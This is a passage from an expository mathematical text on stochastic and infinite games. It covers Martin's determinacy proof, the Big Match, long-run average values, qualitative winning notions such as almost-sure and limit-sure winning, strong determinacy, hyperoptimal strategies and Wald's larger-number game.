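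The one-round game with payoffs ψ(*x*) has a value of at most *v*. Suppose its value were *v* + ε, with ε > 0. Player 1 could then legally claim ψ(*x*) − ε for every *x*, or 0 where this is negative, since lowering each payoff by at most ε lowers the value by at most ε. Player 2's winning strategy would respond by testing some *x*. If her claim there is 0, she can win by claiming 0 forever, which contradicts his strategy being a winning one. If her claim is ψ(*x*) − ε, then a claim below ψ(*x*) has led him to test *x*, which contradicts the definition of ψ(*x*) as the infimum of such claims.

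In the real game, player 2 randomizes optimally for this one-round game, so the average of ψ(*x*) is at most *v*. When he sees the actual result *x*, he picks a function φ that leads his winning strategy to test *x*, with φ(*x*) ≤ ψ(*x*) + δ/2. Here δ is any positive number, and he allows this error because the infimum might not be attained. He imagines that player 1 has claimed this φ, then does the same in the second round with an error of δ/4, in the third with δ/8, and so on. If a result occurs that his winning strategy never tests, he counts the claim as 1 for the rest of the play.

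The average claim never exceeds

*v* + δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = *v* + δ.

The payoff of every play is at most the lower limit of the claims, because either player 2 wins the game of claims or the claims have stayed at 1. By Fatou's lemma, the average of the lower limit is at most the lower limit of the averages, so the expected payoff is at most *v* + δ. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the upper value is at most *v*.

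In the two-round game with the opening claim 0.8, suppose the Devil always tests the mismatch with the higher claim, and tests "Heads" against "Tails" if the two claims are equal. He never tests a match in the first round, so ψ is 1 for matches, and it is 0.6 for both mismatches. The one-round game with these payoffs has value 0.8, and he plays it optimally by tossing a fair coin. If Ada claims exactly 0.6 for both mismatches, he tests "Heads" against "Tails". To make him test "Tails" against "Heads", she has to claim slightly more than 0.6 there, so no function attains the infimum for that mismatch.

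Martin's *A Simple Proof that Determinacy Implies Lebesgue Measurability* (2003) uses the same idea for a sequence of fair coin tosses and a set *A* of sequences. Player 1 claims lower bounds for the probability of *A* after heads and after tails, and their average must be at least her current claim. If, for each opening claim, one of the players can win, then the probability of *A* is the value below which Player 1 can win and above which Player 2 can. Rational claims are enough, so natural numbers can encode all the moves, and the axiom of determinacy applies to every *A*. This gives one proof that, under the axiom, all sets of real numbers are Lebesgue measurable.

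### Approximating a value that the proof doesn't compute

Martin's proof gives no method for calculating the value. The value is the *v* at which the winner of the game of claims changes, and Borel determinacy guarantees that one player has a winning strategy for each *v* without identifying which player.

A *limsup payoff* is the upper limit of the numbers that a function *u* assigns to the histories along a play. For a Büchi objective, *u* is 1 whenever the token is on the target and 0 otherwise. Maitra and Sudderth (1990), in *Borel Stochastic Games With Limsup Payoff*, give a method for calculating the value when *u* depends on the current state.

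Maitra and Sudderth begin with an easier game, in which player 1 may stop whenever she likes and receive *u* of the current state. If she has to stop immediately, her payoff is *u*. If she has at most one more round, the value of each state is the larger of *u* and the value of the one-round game that pays *u* of the next state. Repeating this step gives increasing values, whose limit is the value of the easier game. To solve the limsup game, they iterate such auxiliary games along the infinite ordinals.

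Their chapter also shows that limsup payoffs approximate all bounded Borel payoffs. The value of a game with payoff *f* is the infimum of the values of games with limsup payoffs that are at least *f* in every play. It is also the supremum of the values of games with liminf payoffs that are at most *f* in every play. The second statement follows from the proof. If player 1 can win the game of claims for *v*, let *u* be her current claim after each history when she plays a winning strategy. The liminf of these claims is at most *f* in every play, and she can still guarantee *v* in the game with this payoff. However, defining *u* requires already having her winning strategy.

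### The Big Match

Dean Gillette introduced the Big Match in 1957, and Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson solved it in 1968. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman describe it in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* as a version of the ancient game of odd and even. In each round, player 1 hides one or two pebbles in her hand and player 2 guesses the number. She scores 1 if he is wrong and 0 if he is right. The first time she hides one pebble, play stops, and she receives that round's score in every later round.

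| | He guesses "two" | He guesses "one" |
|---|---|---|
| She hides two | 0, and the game continues | 1, and the game continues |
| She hides one | 1 in this and every later round | 0 in this and every later round |

The payoff is the lower limit of Player 1's average score. Player 2 can limit her expected payoff to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin in every round, since her expected score is then 1/2 whether or not she stops.

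If both players know that the game lasts exactly *T* rounds, player 1 can also secure an average of 1/2. She hides one pebble with probability 1/(*k* + 1) when *k* rounds remain, including the current one. In a game of 99 rounds, this probability is 1/100 in the first round and 1/2 in the last. She can't use this strategy in the infinite game because it has no last round to count back from.

If she fixes in advance how likely she is to stop in each round, player 2 can hold her expected payoff as close to 0 as he likes. For any ε > 0, he chooses *N* so large that the probability that she stops after round *N* is below ε. He guesses "one" for the first *N* rounds and "two" from then on. She gets 0 forever if she stops by round *N*, and 0 in every round after *N* if she never stops. She gains only by stopping after round *N*, so her expected payoff is below ε.

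Blackwell and Ferguson solve this by letting the chance of stopping depend on player 2's past guesses. In Renault's version, player 1 picks a whole number *M* and keeps track of *m*, the number of times player 2 has guessed "one" minus the number of times he has guessed "two". In each round player 1 stops with probability 1/(*m* + *M* + 1)². With *M* = 9, this is 1/100 at the start and 1/400 when *m* = 10. It rises to 1/25 when *m* = −5 and to 1 when *m* = −9. While he guesses "one" she scores well and has little reason to stop, but the more often he guesses "two", the lower her score and the more likely she is to punish him by stopping.

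To see what this guarantees, let a position be worth 1/2 while the game continues, and 1 or 0 after she has stopped, depending on what she then receives. We show by induction on the number of rounds that the expected worth is always at least

*M*/(2(*M* + 1)).

This is true at the start, where the worth is 1/2. After a guess of "two", the rest of her strategy is the same strategy with *M* − 1 in place of *M*, and after a guess of "one" it is the strategy with *M* + 1. Using the bound for these strategies and one round fewer, we get a lower bound for each first guess:

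- "two": 1/(*M* + 1)² + (1 − 1/(*M* + 1)²) · (*M* − 1)/(2*M*) = *M*/(2(*M* + 1))
- "one": (1 − 1/(*M* + 1)²) · (*M* + 1)/(2(*M* + 2)) = *M*/(2(*M* + 1))

If *M* = 0, she stops at once and the bound of 0 holds trivially. The two bounds are equal, so player 2 can't gain by choosing one guess over the other.

If she stops, her payoff equals the worth of the final position. If she never stops, "two" has never led by more than *M*, so the lower limit of her average is at least 1/2. Her expected payoff is therefore at least *M*/(2(*M* + 1)), which is 0.45 for *M* = 9 and 0.49 for *M* = 49. Since *M* can be arbitrarily large, the value is 1/2. The strategy also works in long finite games whose length she doesn't know. Renault shows that her expected average over *T* rounds is at least *M*/(2(*M* + 1)) − *M*/(2*T*), so *M* = 49 guarantees her an expected average above 0.487 over 10,000 rounds.

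Player 1 has no strategy that guarantees exactly 1/2, which Thuijsman and Vrieze mention as well known. Suppose her strategy gives her a positive probability of stopping against some sequence of guesses, and consider the earliest round in which this is possible. Player 2 makes the guesses that lead there, guesses "one" in that round, and tosses a fair coin from then on. She stops in that round with some probability *q* > 0 and gets 0, and otherwise gets 1/2 on average, so her expected payoff is (1 − *q*)/2, which is less than 1/2. If she never stops against any sequence, he guesses "two" forever and she gets 0.

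In the strategy above, she also has to remember the number *m*, which can grow without limit. She can't guarantee anything above the worst payoff using only finitely many memory states or only the round number. But Hansen and colleagues proved that, for every ε > 0, she has an ε-optimal strategy that uses the round number and just two memory states. She has to update her memory at random, because no finite number of states is enough with deterministic updates.

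### Long-run averages in general

The Big Match is one of the *stochastic games* that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, with finitely many states and moves, simultaneous choices and chance. Shapley studied discounted payoffs and proved that the optimality equations still work if the value of a one-round game replaces the maximum or minimum. With discounted sums multiplied by 1 − λ as before, the value of a state is the value of the one-round game that pays

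(1 − λ) × (this round's payoff) + λ × (expected value of the next state).

Both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state, although they may have to randomize.

Renault's first example differs from the Big Match in one entry.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, and the game continues | 1 forever |
| Down | 1 forever | 0 forever |

Let *v* be the discounted value. The entry for "Up" and "Left" is worth λ*v*, and a short calculation gives the one-round game the value 1/(2 − λ*v*). Solving *v* = 1/(2 − λ*v*) gives

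*v* = 1/(1 + √(1 − λ)).

The value is 2/3 for λ = 3/4 and an irrational number, about 0.586, for λ = 1/2. Turn-based games without chance always have rational values when the weights and λ are rational.

As λ tends to 1, the value in this example tends to 1. Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that the discounted values converge in every stochastic game of this kind. For λ close to 1, the values are power series in some root of 1 − λ, which in this example is the square root. In the Big Match the value is 1/2 for every λ. Player 1's optimal chance of stopping there is (1 − λ)/(2 − λ), which decreases as she becomes more patient and is about 0.01 for λ = 0.99.

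In 1981 Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved that every stochastic game with finitely many states and moves has a value for the long-run average. The value is the limit of the discounted values, and Chatterjee and colleagues list the three senses in which it exists. For every ε > 0, each player has a single strategy that is ε-optimal in all of them:

- in the infinite game, even if player 1 receives only the lower limit of the averages while player 2 has to pay the upper limit
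- in all sufficiently long finite games
- in all discounted games with λ close enough to 1

Martin's 1998 theorem also gives a value for the lower limit of the averages and a value for the upper limit, since both are bounded Borel payoffs. It doesn't show that these two values are equal, or that one strategy works for every sufficiently long horizon.

Mertens and Neyman's strategy generalizes the idea behind the Big Match. In each round, player 1 plays an optimal strategy for a discounted game whose discount factor λ depends on a running score. After every round she adds the payoff she received and a small constant to the score, and subtracts the discounted value of the new state. The score never drops below its starting level. A high score moves λ closer to 1, so she plays patiently when she is doing well and for quick gains when she is not. The proof shows that the value of the current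 state at the current discount factor, minus a small correction, is a submartingale, so on average it doesn't fall. As in Martin's proof, this bounds the expected payoff from below.

Long-run values can also be irrational, so in general an algorithm can only approximate them. The value is a limit of discounted values, which lets Chatterjee and colleagues write "the value is above *x*" as a statement about polynomial inequalities between real numbers. Algorithms can decide such statements, and bisection then approximates the value in exponential time. In *Qualitative Analysis of Concurrent Mean-payoff Games*, Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen (2014) report that polynomial memory is enough to compare the value with a rational number. They also report that, even for reachability, this comparison is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers exceeds a given integer.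 The recent polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games requires players to take turns, so it doesn't apply here.

The Mertens–Neyman theorem depends on how one averages the payoffs. In *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges*, Neyman (2026) considers all averaging methods that assign a weight to every set of rounds, subject to three conditions. The set of all rounds has weight 1, the weight of the union of two disjoint sets is the sum of their weights, and moving a set one round later doesn't change its weight. Some of these methods count only certain blocks of rounds, which grow longer and longer but are so rare that they don't affect the ordinary average.

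Player 2 can exploit such a method in the Big Match. Suppose he draws a sequence of guesses at random, with a small probability *p* for "two" in each round. If player 1 stops, she wins with probability *p*. With probability 1, the sequence also contains runs of "two" of every length, and an averaging method that uses only these runs gives her 0 if she never stops. For at least one such sequence, her expected payoff is therefore at most *p*.

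This method depends on the sequence, but Neyman also constructs a single method that works against every strategy of player 1. Under it, she can't guarantee any positive payoff and player 2 can't hold her below 1/2, so the Big Match has no value. For every number between 0 and 1/2, another method makes that number the lower value. Martin's theorem doesn't cover these payoffs. Neyman builds the methods from ultrafilters, which come from the axiom of choice, and applies them to the sequence of expected scores rather than individual plays.

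## Winning surely, almost surely, or up to any margin

In the Big Match, player 1 can guarantee an expected payoff as close to 1/2 as she likes, but not 1/2 itself. Similarly, in a win-or-lose game whose value is 1, player 1 may be able to guarantee winning with any probability below 1, but not with probability 1. "Player 1 can win" therefore has several meanings when the players or the rules use chance.

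### From every play to some play

Two random strategies usually allow many plays. We call a play *possible* if each of its finite beginnings has positive probability. de Alfaro and Henzinger (2000), in *Concurrent Omega-Regular Games*, distinguish six ways in which a player can win against every strategy of the opponent. From strongest to weakest, player 1 wins

- *surely* if she has a strategy with which every possible play is in her objective
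- *almost surely* if she has a strategy that wins with probability 1
- *limit-surely* if for every ε > 0 she has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − ε
- *boundedly* if for some *p* > 0 she has a strategy that wins with probability at least *p*
- *positively* if she has a strategy whose probability of winning is never 0, though it may be arbitrarily small against some opponents
- *existentially* if she has a strategy with which at least one possible play is in her objective.

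A player wins limit-surely if the lower value is 1, and boundedly if it is above 0. In a turn-based game without chance and with a Borel objective, all six notions coincide, because one of the players has a strategy that wins every play.

When players move simultaneously, a player may be able to win almost surely but not surely. Suppose Ada and the Devil play matching pennies until they say the same word, and Ada wins if this ever happens. If she chooses her word by tossing a fair coin in each round, the probability that they still haven't matched after *n* rounds is 2⁻ⁿ, so she wins with probability 1. But she can't win surely, because a play in which they disagree forever is still possible, even though it has probability 0.

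### The hide-or-run game

Winning limit-surely can also differ from winning almost surely. *Concurrent Reachability Games*, by de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, shows this with a game adapted from a 1981 example. Player 1 is hiding behind a small hill and wants to get home dry. Player 2 has one snowball. In each round, Player 1 hides or runs and, at the same time, Player 2 waits or throws.

| | He waits | He throws |
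|---|---|---|
| She hides | the game continues | he has no snowball left, and she walks home |
| She runs | she gets home | she is hit and loses |

If they both do nothing forever, she never gets home, so she loses.

Suppose she runs with probability ε in every round. If he never throws, then with probability 1 she eventually runs and gets home. If he throws in round *k*, she loses only if she hid in the first *k* − 1 rounds and runs in this one, which has probability (1 − ε)ᵏ⁻¹ε. This is at most ε, so she gets home with probability at least 1 − ε whatever he does. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the value is 1 and she wins limit-surely. A smaller ε gives her a better guarantee but can make her take longer to get home. Against an opponent who never throws, she takes 100 rounds on average with ε = 0.01 and 1,000 with ε = 0.001.

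She has no strategy that wins with probability 1. If she never runs while he waits, he can wait forever. Otherwise there is a first round in which she runs with positive probability, and he can throw in that round.

This argument gives player 2 a different reply to each of her strategies. *Qualitative Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2008) describes a single strategy that works against all of them. Player 2 secretly tosses a fair coin before the game. After heads he always waits, and after tails he throws with probability 1/2 in each round until he has thrown. If she never runs, she fails to get home with probability at least 1/2. If she runs in round *n*, he hits her with probability 1/2 · 1/2ⁿ, which is 1/4 for *n* = 1 and 1/2048 for *n* = 10. By running late, she can make this probability as small as she likes, but never 0, so he wins positively but not boundedly.

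Player 1 must be more careful if she has to get home infinitely often. Suppose that after each arrival she returns to the hill and player 2 gets a new snowball. If she uses the same ε on every trip, he can always throw at once, and with probability 1 he eventually hits her. So she must take smaller and smaller risks. To make her win with probability at least 0.99, de Alfaro and Henzinger have her succeed on successive trips with probability at least 0.99^(1/2), 0.99^(1/4), 0.99^(1/8) and so on, whose product is 0.99. This allows a risk of about 0.005 on the first trip, 0.0025 on the second and so on. She has to count the trips to follow this strategy.

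### What the opponent can do instead

If player 1 can't win in one of these senses, player 2 can win in a matching weaker sense. The table pairs the senses and shows which player succeeds in each game.

| Player 1's aim | Player 2's aim | Repeated matching pennies | Hide-or-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| win surely | win existentially | player 2 | player 2 |
| win almost surely | win positively | player 1 | player 2 |
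| win limit-surely | win boundedly | player 1 | player 1 |

The two aims in the same row can't both succeed. For finite graphs with ω-regular objectives, de Alfaro and Henzinger proved that one of them always does, even if the players move simultaneously and the rules involve chance. Chatterjee and colleagues later filled several gaps in the original article.

**Sure and existential winning.** If player 2 could see player 1's move before choosing his own and could also decide the results of all chance moves, the game would be turn-based and without chance, so one player would have a winning strategy. If it is player 1, the same strategy wins surely in the real game. If it is player 2, he can choose among all his moves with equal probability in the real game. In every round there is then a positive probability that he picks the winning reply and the chance moves turn out as he needs, so a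 play that he wins is possible whatever player 1 does.

Because the value exists, either player 1 wins limit-surely or player 2 wins boundedly. If player 1 can't win limit-surely, her lower value is below 1. The upper value equals the lower value, so player 2 has a strategy that keeps player 1's probability of winning below some number smaller than 1.

**Almost-sure and positive winning.** A value of 1 doesn't determine whether player 1 can win almost surely. If she can't, then for each of her strategies player 2 has a reply that keeps her probability of winning below 1. The theorem states that a single strategy of player 2 does this against all of hers, as the secret coin does in hide-or-run, where the value is 1.

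Chatterjee and Henzinger report that winning limit-surely and winning almost surely are equivalent in turn-based games on finite graphs with chance and ω-regular objectives. Player 1 always has an optimal strategy in these games, so if the value is 1, she can win with probability 1. Winning surely is a stronger condition. For example, if a chance state leads to the target or back to itself with probability 1/2 each, player 1 reaches the target almost surely but not surely.

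### A fair coin between two unattained values

For any threshold *c* from 0 to 1, we can ask whether player 1 has a strategy that wins with probability at least *c* against every strategy of player 2, or whether player 2 has a strategy that keeps that probability below *c* against every strategy of player 1. In *On Strong Determinacy of Countable Stochastic Games*, Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2017) call a game *weakly determined* if every state has a value. They call it *strongly determined* for a threshold *c* if, from every state, one of the players has such a strategy.

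As with payoff thresholds, strong determinacy can fail only when *c* equals the value. It holds even then in turn-based games with a Borel payoff and no chance, but it can fail if the game involves chance.

Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2010), in *Qualitative Reachability in Stochastic BPA Games*, give a turn-based example. A fair coin sends the token to a state of value 1 or to a state of value 0, and neither value is attained. With the probabilities that Kiefer and colleagues use in a related game, it works like this:

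- After heads, player 1 names a whole number *m* and then reaches the target with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵐ.
- After tails, player 2 names a whole number *n*, and player 1 then reaches the target with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

Her overall probability of reaching the target is

½(1 − 2⁻ᵐ) + ½ · 2⁻ⁿ = ½ + ½(2⁻ⁿ − 2⁻ᵐ).

She can guarantee a probability of nearly 1/2 by choosing a large *m*, and he can hold her to only slightly more than 1/2 by choosing a large *n*, so the value is 1/2. But her probability is at least 1/2 exactly when *m* ≥ *n*. Whatever number one player chooses, the other could have chosen a larger one, so neither player has a winning strategy for the threshold "at least 1/2". The same is true of "above 1/2".

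Choosing the number at random doesn't help either player. If player 1 does so, 2⁻ᵐ still has a positive average δ, and player 2 can pick *n* so large that 2⁻ⁿ is below δ. Player 1 can respond in the same way if player 2 chooses at random.

If the players named their numbers one after the other, the second to choose would win. The coin prevents this by letting only one of them ever name a number, so neither can respond to the other's choice. The probability still depends on both choices.

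### Which thresholds cause trouble

In this game, each player has infinitely many moves in one state. Kiefer and colleagues worked out how such states affect turn-based games with chance and countably many states. A game is *finitely branching* if each state has finitely many outgoing arrows. In the table, *c* is any number strictly between 0 and 1. "Yes" means that every game of that kind is strongly determined for the threshold, and "positional" means that the winner always has a positional strategy without random choice. Where the table has only "yes", the winner may need infinite memory.

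| Objective | Branching | above 0 | above *c* | at least *c* | equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | finite | yes, positional | yes, positional | yes | yes, positional |
| Büchi | finite | yes | no | no | yes, positional |
| Any Borel set | finite | yes | no | no | yes |
| Reachability | infinite | yes, positional | no | no | yes |
| Büchi | infinite | yes | no | no | yes |
| Any Borel set | infinite | yes | no | no | yes |

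The table also covers safety and co-Büchi objectives if we exchange the players and replace *c* by 1 − *c*. For example, safety with "at least *c*" behaves like reachability with "above 1 − *c*", and co-Büchi with "above 0" behaves like Büchi with "equal to 1".

Brázdil and colleagues proved that finitely branching reachability games are strongly determined for every threshold. Let *v* be the value of the starting state. At each of player 2's states, the value is the smallest among the values of its finitely many successors, so he has a move to a state of the same value. If he always makes such a move, the probability of reaching the target is at most *v*, so he wins for the threshold "above *v*".

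The threshold "at least *v*" takes more work. When *v* is positive and player 2 has no strategy that keeps the probability strictly below *v*, Brázdil and colleagues restrict the game to moves that preserve the value and to states where player 2 likewise cannot keep the probability strictly below the state's value. They prove that this leaves the values unchanged. Finite branching also ensures that player 1 can get within any positive error of the value in a bounded number of moves.

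Player 1 first plays to reach the target with probability more than *v*/2 within some number of moves. If she hasn't reached it by then, she plays for more than half of the value of the current state, again within a bounded number of moves, and so on. After *i* stages, her probability of having reached the target falls short of *v* by less than *v*/2ⁱ, so in the long run it is at least *v*. If player 2 ever makes a move that raises the value, player 1 switches to a strategy that secures half of the increase.

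Kiefer and colleagues rebuild the coin game as a finitely branching Büchi game. Player 2 names a number *n* by walking along an infinite row of states and leaving at the *n*-th, after which player 1 wins with probability 2⁻ⁿ. All states in the row are target states, so if he stays forever he visits targets infinitely often and player 1 wins. He must therefore leave at some point. Player 1 has a similar row without target states, so she must leave it too.

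The same trick fails for reachability. If player 2's row contained a target, player 1 would win as soon as player 2 entered it, and if the row contained none, player 2 could walk along it forever and win.

### Why probability 1 is different

No entry in the last column of the table is "no". Kiefer and colleagues proved that every turn-based game with countably many states is strongly determined for the threshold 1, for every Borel objective and even with infinite branching. This means that from each state, either player 1 has a strategy that wins almost surely or player 2 has a strategy that wins with positive probability.

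Player 2's task is easier when player 1 must win with probability 1 than when the threshold is 1/2. In the coin game, a small gain after tails can outweigh a small loss after heads, but at threshold 1 nothing can make up for a positive probability of losing.

The proof first treats each history as a separate state, so that a state determines what player 1 still has to achieve. It then removes states in stages:

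1. Remove all states whose value is below 1.
2. In the remaining game, player 1 can no longer move to the removed states, so some of the other values may fall. Remove all states whose value is now below 1. A state with no moves left counts as lost for her.
3. Repeat this, through the infinite ordinals if necessary, until every remaining state has value 1 in the remaining game.

In the coin game, the state where player 1 names a number *m* has value 1. But each *m* leads to a state of value 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, and all these states disappear in the first stage. Player 1 then has no moves left in her original state, so it disappears in the second stage.

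**Player 2 wins positively from every removed state.** When the state was removed, he had a strategy that kept player 1's probability of winning below 1 in the game remaining at that stage. He follows it while the play stays in that game. If the play enters a state removed earlier, he switches to his strategy for that state. In either case, player 1's probability of winning is below 1.

**Player 1 wins almost surely from every remaining state.** She never moves to a removed state. Since every remaining state has value 1, she has a strategy from each of them that wins with probability at least 2/3. She follows one of these until the winning probability it guarantees, given the history so far, drops below 1/3, then starts again with a strategy that guarantees 2/3 from the current state.

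After any such reset, the probability of another one is at most 1/2. Suppose player 2 could cause another reset with probability *p* > 1/2. Her guarantee would then be below 1/3, and he could hold her to at most 1/3 from there. So her probability of winning would be at most

*p*/3 + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 2*p*/3 < 2/3,

although she had just secured 2/3. With probability 1, therefore, she resets only finitely often.

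After the last reset, her probability of winning given the history never drops below 1/3. By Lévy's zero-one law, this probability tends to 0 on almost every play that she loses. Since it can't tend to 0, she wins with probability 1.

### Finite graphs

The resetting strategy comes from Hugo Gimbert and Florian Horn, who proved an earlier version of the theorem. Their result, called *qualitative determinacy*, covers turn-based games with chance on finite graphs, for Borel objectives that, like Büchi and parity objectives, don't depend on how a play begins (*prefix-independent* objectives). Gimbert and Horn hoped that it would extend beyond finite graphs, and Kiefer and colleagues' theorem doesn't require finite graphs or prefix-independent objectives.

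For parity objectives on finite graphs, both players have positional optimal strategies, so strong determinacy holds for every threshold, including the value.

Finite graphs are simpler partly because they have only finitely many values, so there is a smallest positive one. Suppose a token moves by chance alone on a finite graph and can reach the target from every state. Then there are *N* and *p* > 0 such that, from any state, the token reaches the target within *N* moves with probability at least *p*. It therefore eventually reaches the target with probability 1.

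This fails on infinite graphs. Kiefer and colleagues mention a gambler who wins each bet with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses it. If every bet is for one coin, a gambler who starts with *n* coins is eventually ruined with probability (2/3)ⁿ, which is positive for every *n* but below 0.02 for *n* = 10.

### Several objectives at once

A designer may want one requirement to hold on every play and another only with probability 1. Chatterjee and Piterman study turn-based games on finite graphs where player 1 must use a single strategy to win one parity objective surely and another almost surely. They adapt Martin's proof for simultaneous games to show that either she has such a strategy or player 2 has one that always prevents her from meeting both objectives this way.

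Notions of winning that coincide for a single objective can differ when requirements are combined. In one of their examples, only player 1 has choices. She can toss a fair coin or give up and move the token to Left. Heads moves the token to Right, and tails lets her choose again. Once the token reaches Left or Right, it stays there forever. She must surely reach one of them, and she wants it to be Right.

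If she gives up after *N* tails, she surely ends in Left or Right, and she reaches Right with probability 1 − 2⁻ᴺ. So while surely meeting the first requirement, she can meet the second limit-surely but not almost surely. If she never gives up, an endless run of tails is possible, which breaks the first requirement. If she gives up after some number of tails, she ends in Left with positive probability.

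Graf, Lin and Majumdar (2026), in *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, examine more general combinations of requirements on finite graphs, where each basic requirement is that a reachability or safety objective holds with probability 1 or with positive probability. Designers need such combinations, for instance, to express that a component must keep its guarantees if its environment meets certain assumptions.

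Some combinations are undetermined even in a tiny turn-based game. Player 1 moves first and either stops or continues. If she continues, player 2 moves to Left or Right, where the play ends. Player 1 wins if one of these two statements is true:

- The play ends in Left with probability 1.
- She stops with positive probability, and the play ends in Right with positive probability.

If she always stops, she loses. Her other strategies fall into two groups, and so do his.

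| | He always moves to Left | He sometimes moves to Right |
|---|---|---|
| She always continues | she wins | he wins |
| She sometimes stops and sometimes continues | he wins | she wins |

Neither player has a winning strategy, as in matching pennies without randomization. But in this game tossing a coin doesn't help player 1, because a random choice between the two rows is a strategy in the lower row. Her objective depends on the probabilities, so it isn't a set of plays, and Martin's theorem on expected payoffs doesn't apply.

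Graf and colleagues also determine which combinations are safe:

| How the requirements combine | Which kinds of requirement | Determined? |
|---|---|---|
| all must hold | probability 1 and positive probability | yes |
| at least one must hold | probability 1 and positive probability | yes |
| any mixture of "and" and "or" | only probability 1, or only positive probability | yes |
| any mixture of "and" and "or" | both kinds | no |

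The simplest case is a list of objectives that must each hold with positive probability. If player 1 has a strategy that achieves this for each objective, she can pick one of these strategies at random before the game, and every objective then has positive probability. If she has no such strategy for one of the objectives, player 2 can make sure that it has probability 0, so she can't satisfy the whole list.

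For the determined combinations, deciding who wins is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. For the others, deciding whether player 1 has a winning strategy is at least as hard as any problem in NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates checkable in exponential time. Whether an algorithm exists for all of them is unknown.

### Doing strictly better than the value

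In *Beyond Optimality*, Asadi, Brice and Henzinger (2026) call a strategy *hyperoptimal* if it always gives its player strictly more than the value, although some opponents can bring the result arbitrarily close to that value.

In hide-or-run, the thrower's secret coin is a hyperoptimal strategy. The runner's value is 1, so she can get home with probability as close to 1 as she likes, but against this strategy her probability is always below 1. Winning positively when the opponent's value is 1 is therefore a special case of hyperoptimality.

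If the thrower has a hyperoptimal strategy, the runner can't have an optimal one. Asadi and colleagues show that the converse is false, using a version of the game with an explosive snowball. If he throws while she is hiding, the explosion partly hits her, and she receives 1/2. She still receives 1 if she gets home and 0 if he hits her while she is running or if the game continues forever.

The value is 1/2. The thrower can hold her to 1/2 by throwing at once. If she runs with probability ε in every round, she gets 1 if she gets home before he throws and (1 − ε)/2 on average otherwise, so she can guarantee nearly 1/2 by choosing a small ε.

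**The runner has no optimal strategy.** If she never runs while he waits, he waits forever and she receives 0. Otherwise he throws in the first round in which her probability *p* of running is positive, and she receives (1 − *p*)/2 on average.

**The thrower has no hyperoptimal strategy.** If his probability of throwing is above 1/2 in every round, she always hides. He eventually throws with probability 1, and she receives 1/2. Otherwise, in some round this probability is at most 1/2, and she hides until that round and then runs. If he has already thrown, she receives 1/2, and if not, she gets home with probability at least 1/2. So her expected payoff is at least 1/2.

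| | Ordinary snowball | Explosive snowball |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 1/2 |
| Can the runner guarantee the value? | no | no |
| Can the thrower hold her to the value? | yes | yes |
| Can the thrower always hold her below the value? | yes | no |

With the explosive snowball, neither player wins the threshold game for "at least 1/2". If we replace the payoff of 1/2 with a fair coin toss that either sends the runner home or makes her lose, we get a reachability game on a finite graph that isn't strongly determined at threshold 1/2. So simultaneous moves can cause strong determinacy to fail, just as infinitely many states can.

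Asadi and colleagues therefore separate four questions about a player and a number α, each of which follows from the one before:

1. Is the value above α?
2. Does the player have a strategy that always gives more than α?
3. Does the player have a strategy that always gives at least α?
4. Is the value at least α?

If α is the value, the answer to question 1 is no and the answer to question 4 is yes. Question 2 is then whether a hyperoptimal strategy exists, and question 3 is whether an optimal one exists.

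Hyperoptimal strategies can look complicated. If the thrower in hide-or-run decides afresh in each round, the strategy equivalent to his secret coin is to throw with probability 1/4 in round 1 and, if he hasn't thrown yet, 1/6 in round 2, 1/10 in round 3, 1/18 in round 4 and so on. He has to count the rounds, and no finite-memory strategy of this form is hyperoptimal. Once the thrower fixes a finite-memory strategy, what remains is a finite game in which only the runner moves, and she has a reply that gets her home with probability 1.

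The secret coin is much simpler, since it only chooses between two positional strategies. Asadi and colleagues considered games with simultaneous moves and payoffs that depend on the final state, where either only one state is not final or the player's payoffs are never positive, as for a thrower who loses 1 if the runner gets home. They proved that if a hyperoptimal strategy exists in such a game, the player can obtain one by secretly tossing a coin in advance to choose between two positional optimal strategies. In games with only one non-final state, an algorithm can answer question 2 in polynomial time. When payoffs of both signs and several non-final states occur together, it is open whether a coin and two positional strategies are always enough.

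## Games without a value: hidden moves, infinite choices and limited strategies

In hide-or-run the runner can't attain the value, but a value exists because the game meets the assumptions of Martin's 1998 theorem. Both players choose from finitely many moves, see every earlier round and may use any strategy, and exactly one of them wins each play. If one of these assumptions fails, the lower value can be below the upper value, even when the objective is very simple.

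### The larger number wins

In 1945 Abraham Wald described a game in which both players name a whole number at the same time and the larger number wins. *Zero-sum games with charges* (Flesch, Vermeulen and Zseleva, 2017) studies a version in which player 1 also wins ties. The winner is known after one round, so player 1's objective is clopen.

Suppose player 1 chooses her number at random, with any distribution. The probabilities of her numbers add up to 1, so for every ε > 0 there is an *N* such that she names *N* or more with probability below ε. If player 2 names this *N*, player 1 wins with probability below ε. So each of her strategies has worst outcome 0, and the lower value is 0.

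The same argument works against player 2. For any random strategy he uses, there is an *N* such that he names a number greater than *N* with probability below ε. If player 1 names this *N*, she wins with probability above 1 − ε, so the upper value is 1.

For example, player 1 could toss a fair coin until it comes up heads and name the number of tosses. She then names 11 or more with probability 1/1024, so player 2 wins with probability 1023/1024 by naming 11. But if he always names 11, she can name 11 too and win every time.

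The gap appears only because both players have infinitely many choices. If player 1 could name only numbers up to 1,000, player 2 would win by naming 1,001. Wald also proved that a game of this kind has a value whenever one player has finitely many moves and the other has countably many, as Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) recall in *All Games Have Equilibria*.

### Strategies that favour no number

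The proof uses *countable additivity*, the rule that the probabilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to the probability of naming any number. Some theorists require only *finite additivity*, where the probabilities of two disjoint sets add up to the probability of their union. A player may then use a strategy we can call *diffuse*, which gives every single number probability 0 and so names a number above *N* with probability 1, however large *N* is. Neyman's averaging methods for the Big Match likewise give each single round weight 0.

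If both players use diffuse strategies, player 1's probability of winning depends on how we calculate it:

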